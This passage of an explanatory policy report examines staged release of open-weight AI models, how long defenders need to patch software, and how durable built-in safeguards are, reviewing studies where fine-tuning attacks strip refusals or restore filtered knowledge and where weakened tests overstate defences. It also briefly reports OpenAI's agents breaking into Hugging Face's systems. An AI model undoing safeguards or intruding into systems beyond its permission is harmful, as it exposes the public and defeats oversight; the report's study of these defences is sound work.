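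Anthropic gave two less worrying reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were still within the usual 90 days, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The first reason was weaker by November, when the share for reviewed reports was still only 25%, although newer reports continue to lower the figure.

Severity accounts for some of the gap between Anthropic's two groups. Of the first 1,129 reports Anthropic sent without review, the model had rated only 175 as serious, and busy volunteers may reasonably leave minor flaws for later. The number of reports probably matters too, but these totals can't show how much because the programmes covered different software.

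Companies that search their own code seem to do much better at patching. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code with a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers controlling the code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Neither figure comes with a count of the flaws left open, so the fix rates are unknown. Still, the first and third columns of the head-start table probably fit a browser maker better, while the columns with a quarter of flaws fixed fit small open-source projects.

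### Rivals, outsiders and testers

A developer can hold back only its own weights. If it plans to withhold them for 210 days and a rival publishes an equivalent model after 120, exposure is then 67% instead of the intended 17%, and waiting the remaining 90 days adds no protection. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues.

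Rivals don't always catch up so quickly. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, and Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until 82 days after Z.ai's announcement. If nobody else released an equivalent in between, Z.ai could have held its model for most of that time, rather than for two weeks or not at all, before a competitor made the hold pointless. Waiting would have lost it users and publicity, and a typical fix still takes longer than 82 days.

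A more basic objection is Lambert's view that an open-weight Mythos would have done little lasting damage in April, which implies that months of private access prevented little harm. Glasswing's partners found 10,000 or more flaws, but that total doesn't settle the question because nobody knows how many of them would have led to attacks.

Another objection is that the programme leaves out most of the defenders who need these tools. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by June, and estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. But the number of partners understates the programme's reach. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. When one of these organisations releases a fix, it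 protects every customer who installs it.

This selection works less well for code that only its owner can see, or for a small firm whose product nobody thought to include. Defenders also need a capable model during an attack, when there is no time to apply for access. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because closed American models had declined to help, according to Axios. If Z.ai had been limiting GLM-5.2 to selected partners at the time, Hugging Face might have had to use a weaker model.

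Z.ai argued for wide access when it announced GLM-5.3, but gave the model to selected partners first. The argument and the restriction are compatible if the restricted stage is short, but defenders fix fewer vulnerabilities in a shorter stage.

A hold of a week or two also lets outside testers examine a model while the developer can still change its plans. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its service before publishing the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI reported preliminary results on 23 July, about a week before the weights were due. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after the model's weights did. In these cases, the length of the hold mattered less than whether testers could finish before the release date. Testing during the hold is also useful only if a bad result would stop the release, and stopping it is harder once the developer has announced a date.

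Two weeks may be enough to learn that a model is dangerous, but repairing the software it endangers takes months. A developer that announces a short hold should say whether it is meant to allow time for testing the model or for repairing the software.

### Ending a stage when the fixes are installed

All the holds of 2026 had a target date. A stage meant to protect users would work better if it ended when vendors had fixed an agreed share of the flaws and enough machines had installed the fixes. Coordinated disclosure already includes a weaker version of this rule, in which a researcher usually waits about 45 days after a patch to publish the details if the patch arrives before the 90-day deadline. On the illustrative curve, 42% of machines are still exposed at that point.

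A developer could instead wait until exposure falls to 25%. If a fix takes 100 days, that would happen about 178 days after the first report. Exposure would never fall to 5%, because the curve assumes that owners never patch 10% of machines. If vendors fix only a quarter of the flaws, average exposure can't fall below about 78%, however long the developer waits. A rule that set its target below these minimums would turn a staged release into an unintended permanent ban.

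The rule therefore has to specify which software counts. Browsers and operating systems that update themselves are good candidates, since their makers can see how many installations have the fix. Abandoned products are poor candidates because waiting won't help their owners. The rule also needs a final date and a clause that ends the stage early if someone else publishes an equivalent model.

Developers and software companies would both have reasons to manipulate a rule that delays release until reported flaws are fixed. A developer impatient to publish could search carelessly and report few flaws. A software company that sells a competing closed model could fix its flaws slowly to delay a free rival. An outside body such as AISI or CAISI could reduce both problems by choosing which software to search and checking the flaw counts, although neither can make a foreign developer wait.

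A staged release also creates some danger, because attackers can study every fix that vendors publish before the weights come out. If hundreds of fixes come out just before the weights do, administrators have to install them all while attackers gain a better tool for exploiting the unpatched flaws. One recent release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Vendors that can update their users automatically should therefore publish and ship each fix at the same time, and the model's developer should wait for a while after the last large batch of fixes before releasing the weights.

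Funding repairs would probably reduce exposure more than delaying the release longer. If vendors fix a quarter of flaws, extending defenders' head start from 210 to 420 days lowers exposure only from 79% to 78%. If vendors fix half, exposure falls to 59% with the original 210 days. Lbath and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for reviewing reports and writing patches before they pay for finding more flaws.

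They also want finders to confirm each flaw and send a proposed fix with it. Patch the Planet's results give some support to this, since maintainers accepted 69% of the patches it submitted. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which writes fixes for selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53% of them. Developers could make this a condition of early access, so that partners who receive the model to search other people's code also have to help repair it.

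## Whether safeguards can last when no one can update them

Developers can make a release safer by waiting for vendors to repair their software. They can also build safeguards into the model and publish the weights only if those safeguards survive a defined amount of modification. The safeguards have to be part of the weights because anyone running the model on their own machine can leave out a filter or monitor supplied with it.

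*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at best make this difficult and expensive. Researchers call the effort required to undo a safeguard its durability.

A developer can replace a closed model's safeguard, but an open model's safeguard has to last for as long as people keep copies of the model, including against methods invented after the developer tested it. In the patching formula, the share that never updates is effectively 100% among people who want to misuse a model. Judging by the Ollama servers, few honest users would install a safer version either.

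### What it costs to hold for three years

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay about biological risk, measures durability in money. It uses Epoch AI's estimates that hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these make a given result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. If the cost of undoing a safeguard falls at the same rate, a safeguard that must still cost an attacker B dollars after T years has to cost C dollars to undo today:

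**C = B × gᵀ**

Here g is the yearly fall in cost. The table shows what it takes to keep out an attacker with $10,000.

| Time the safeguard must hold | Cost to undo today, hardware gains only (g = 1.4) | Cost to undo today, hardware and algorithms (g = 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | $12,000 | $23,000 |
| 3 years | $27,000 | $740,000 |
| 10 years | $290,000 | $17 billion |

The period in the first row matches the longer head start for defenders considered earlier, and the period in the last row is roughly how long the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use. No safeguard could reach $17 billion, because an attacker would train a new model rather than spend that much. The cost of training from scratch therefore limits how durable a safeguard can be, and that cost is falling too. The essay estimates that Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, cost about $10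 million to train. At the faster rate, in about four years an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 to train.

These rates are rough, and according to the essay, algorithms tend to improve in jumps. A new attack method could also suddenly make a safeguard almost useless, and testers can't estimate how hard an attack would be with a method that doesn't exist yet.

### What each method changes in the model

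Safety tuning trains a capable model to decline harmful requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that this training often acts as a wrapper around abilities the model still has. A little more training can remove the wrapper, and Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Hosting sites struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules. People may not need a modified copy for cyberattacks, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit requests that stated no malicious purpose.

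Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's weights hard to retrain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR. The developer first trains the model to do badly on a dangerous subject, then repeatedly simulates an attacker trying to restore the knowledge. After each simulated attack, the developer adjusts the pre-attack weights so that a similar attack would achieve less, while a second training objective preserves the model's other abilities.

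TAR was tested on a model with 8 billion parameters against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. On multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. An earlier method of removing knowledge lowered this to 31%, but the attacks brought the average back up to 65%. With TAR, the score was 28% before the attacks and 35% after them. In cybersecurity, TAR held the score after attacks to 29%, compared with 46% for the unprotected model. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points.

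Filtering the training data stops a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the models still resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of threat-related text. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

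The essay on tamper resistance estimates that those 10,000 steps cost about $200, and takes that as the cost of undoing the filter. But the filter withstood that attack, so the true cost could be higher. It would have to be about 3,700 times as high to meet the three-year target of $740,000.

Modular training lets a model learn dangerous material but confines it to parts the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with small added modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep it in a version for vetted laboratories. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted,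 one training run produces 16 possible versions.

Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between models with the module deleted and ordinary ones grew with size. But the attack in the durability test used only about 0.5 million tokens, one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues describe it as modelling a limited adversary. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is an imperfect guide to what someone could do with them. They caution in their summary that larger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

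Modular training may have an advantage when developers can't label all their data, as is normal with text from the web. In one test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. The filtered model then performed as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. The modular model matched an ordinary model at 60%, which is a clear improvement but still leaves considerable ability in those subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models.

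*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combines filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The combined method required 3 times as much text as filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at about 1 billion.

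The largest suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone, but that was still only about 0.01% of the amount it had originally trained on. When the researchers continued the attack, the suppressed model's results on medical questions ended up level with those of a model trained with finer-grained filtering.

Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in one study and held at 300 million in another, but the studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures. Glarou and Jaggi asked when a filtered model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which may happen well before it can answer difficult questions. A rule requiring resistance to "100 million tokens" would mean very little unless it also specified the subject, model size and measure.

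### What happened when outsiders tested the claims

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests that the developers of TAR and another safeguard had used, running each attack five times with some random variation. In the developers' original tests, two of the three repeated TAR attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded, scoring about 45% on the biosecurity questions. When Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated them, the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

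An attacker can keep the best result and discard the rest. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). An average over many attacks, such as the 35% reported for TAR, can therefore look reassuring even when one of the attacks succeeds.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The protected model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 74% to 5%, and it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On one test of other harmful requests, it complied 32% of the time, up from 22%. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the current version claims hundreds. Casper and colleagues likewise put the best durability confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps, and they add that even thousands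 of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each combination of model and attack, it searched 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some altered models complied with everything but had become too incompetent to help anyone.

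The worst attack raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, but early tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results. One defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but against the full-strength version the score was at least 0.82 with either of the two defences tested this way. A developer who tested only against the weakened attack could therefore truthfully report that the defence had worked.

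Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so their results don't apply to filtering. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, testing safeguards only against retraining is also incomplete, because people can get round some safeguards without changing the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test and Moonshot's filter

Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested the worst case by fine-tuning the model for biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. The fine-tuned version did slightly better than other open models in biology, but not by enough to change what people could already do with open models.

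This test doesn't depend on the safeguards lasting, because it measures what the model can do without them. Its main weakness is that OpenAI could use only the methods and tools of 2025, while people can go on improving gpt-oss for years. The larger version had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. OpenAI also ran the test itself, but as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

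Moonshot tried to reduce the ability itself by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering reduced the gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

The filter had some effect, since the model failed about twice as many tasks as it would have otherwise. But the scores are for the model as Moonshot trained it, so they don't show how much of the difference would remain if someone trained it on the material the filter removed. They also suggest that hacking is hard to filter because much of it depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wants to keep.

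Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or for behaviors such as refusing requests. They consider it an open question how filtering affects abilities that help both attackers and defenders, including hacking. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can also look it up. They report that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text that contained the answer. When an attack is built from a published fix, the fix supplies much of the missing information, and no developer can filter that out beforehand.

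### How to write the requirement

Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing from how safes are certified. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean the safe can't be opened, and a buyer who expects a longer attack can choose a stronger safe. A similar rule for models needs four parts.

- **Attacker budget.** The rule should state how much money, expert time and training data the testers get. They should also have a capable AI agent to help them, because a real attacker can use one in place of some expertise. To protect against a $10,000 attacker for 210 days, the table suggests about $23,000 of computing.
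- **Capability ceiling.** Testers should measure what the altered model can do, for instance how many recent fixes it turns into working attacks. Counting the steps needed to stop it refusing would say little about harm. The ceiling should refer to a fixed date, since otherwise each release could raise the limit for the next.
- **Testers.** People whom the developer did not choose should run the attacks, and they should report the best result as well as the average. They should also measure what the safeguard costs in ordinary usefulness.
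- **Consequence of failure.** The developer would keep the weights private until a revised version passed. It could offer the model through a controlled service in the meantime. A fine after publication would come too late.

A pass would still be weak evidence that the safeguard would hold against a patient attacker. If 40 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be about 7%. At that rate, another 40 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Testers can spend more to narrow the uncertainty, but they can't test attack methods that don't exist yet, so the rule should include a safety margin, with a larger one for harms that would take years to repair.

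### What existing rules ask for

California came closest to a binding rule with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. The US standards agency NIST has issued draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models.

| | Attacker budget | Capability ceiling | Testers | If the model fails |
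|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not fixed, but the developer had to consider later modifications | No unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties | The developer, with yearly outside audits | No release |
| EU code | Realistic attackers, including those who fine-tune the model | Risk levels that the developer defines | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators | Restrict, withhold or withdraw the model |
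| NIST guidance | Not fixed | Left to the developer | Mainly the developer | Nothing binding |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have made the original developer responsible for fine-tuned copies, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In effect, developers would have had to consider attackers with millions of dollars to spend, far more than any published durability test has covered. However, they would only have had to take reasonable care, and the shutdown switch requirement applied only to copies under their control. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but sets no durability test.

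The EU code is more explicit about tampering. It calls for developers of the most capable models to build safeguards that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and to take account of how they will release the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code stresses safeguards and documentation before release because open weights are hard to monitor afterwards. Signing the code is voluntary, although the Act behind it is law. The code gives no figure for the attacker's budget, so two developers could run very different tests and both report that they had followed it.

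NIST's guidance is weaker because developers can ignore it. Qi and colleagues cite it as an early sign that policymakers see durable safeguards as a possible way to manage open models. Their results are a good reason for any law that requires durable safeguards to specify how durability will be tested.

### Whom a higher cost would stop

Safeguards can deter some attackers even if no method has stopped a determined one. A state agency can pay for experts and computing, and may have its own model anyway. But most potential attackers are not states, and some will give up if misuse requires $20,000 and several weeks of skilled work.

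That reply has a gap, because one person can undo the safeguard and then share the altered model with everyone else. In an invented example, 50 groups are able to undo a safeguard, and each has a 2% chance of publishing the result. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If a more durable safeguard reduces the number of able groups to five, the chance falls to 10%. Making a safeguard harder to undo can therefore protect against people who would never have attempted the work themselves, but only until someone publishes a copy.

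How much this matters depends on the threat. Accidents are the easiest case, because there is no adversary. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning, such as a business does to adapt a model, made models more willing to help with dangerous requests. One defence reduced the average harmfulness score after such fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. A company building a customer-service tool would benefit from that modest protection.

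Ease of use matters a great deal for abusive images because many of the people who make them have little skill or money. A durable safeguard in the first widely used model could have stopped many of them. Adding one now would do less, because altered image generators already circulate.

Durable safeguards are probably most valuable in biology. Filtering training data works better on bodies of scientific knowledge than on general skills, and an attacker has to find suitable data to restore what is missing. Few hobbyists would have a reason to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses and post the model online, whereas many people enjoy sharing models that never refuse. The essay on tamper resistance raises the fair objection that anyone who can afford to produce a biological weapon may not be put off by a $10,000 computing bill. The safeguard would then stop only those who had little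 chance of succeeding anyway, though it might still slow a small group that had a laboratory but lacked expertise.

Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning on such genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

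Durable safeguards help least against attacks that exploit published software fixes. The attacker pays to undo the safeguard once and can then use the altered model on every later fix. Spread over a campaign as large as the one against PaperCut, $20,000 would come to about $51 for each of the 395 organisations identified. The safeguard also delays the attacker only once. If undoing it took three weeks, it would protect people who patched during those weeks, but it would not delay attacks on the next flaw. For this threat, installing fixes faster gives more lasting protection.

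Another objection is that filtering takes abilities away from defenders too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that professionals need open models for authorised security testing and for work with sensitive data. A weak safeguard could leave defenders worse off than attackers, because a criminal group may be willing to spend $200 to restore a missing skill, while a volunteer who maintains a small library will probably use the weaker model.

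Modular training is a partial solution, since a developer could publish the reduced model and offer the full one to vetted defenders through a service. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called it a promising way to make open models safer. But this arrangement wouldn't help someone like Madhavapeddy, who was not on the approved list. Defenders who can't send their data to an outside company would also lack the removed skills.

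The last objection is that a strict rule would end open release. A rule requiring refusals to survive a full-strength attack would do that, because all 21 models in *TamperBench* would fail it, including small ones that could do little damage. A rule based on what the altered model can do would let the small models through. It would probably also have allowed gpt-oss in 2025, since OpenAI's worst-case version added little to what people could already do. It would be much harder for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro to pass, since its hacking score rose by 48 points even after filtering. Moonshot would have to cut the model's hacking ability much further, show that the remaining increase was acceptable, or keep the weights private until defenders had caught up.
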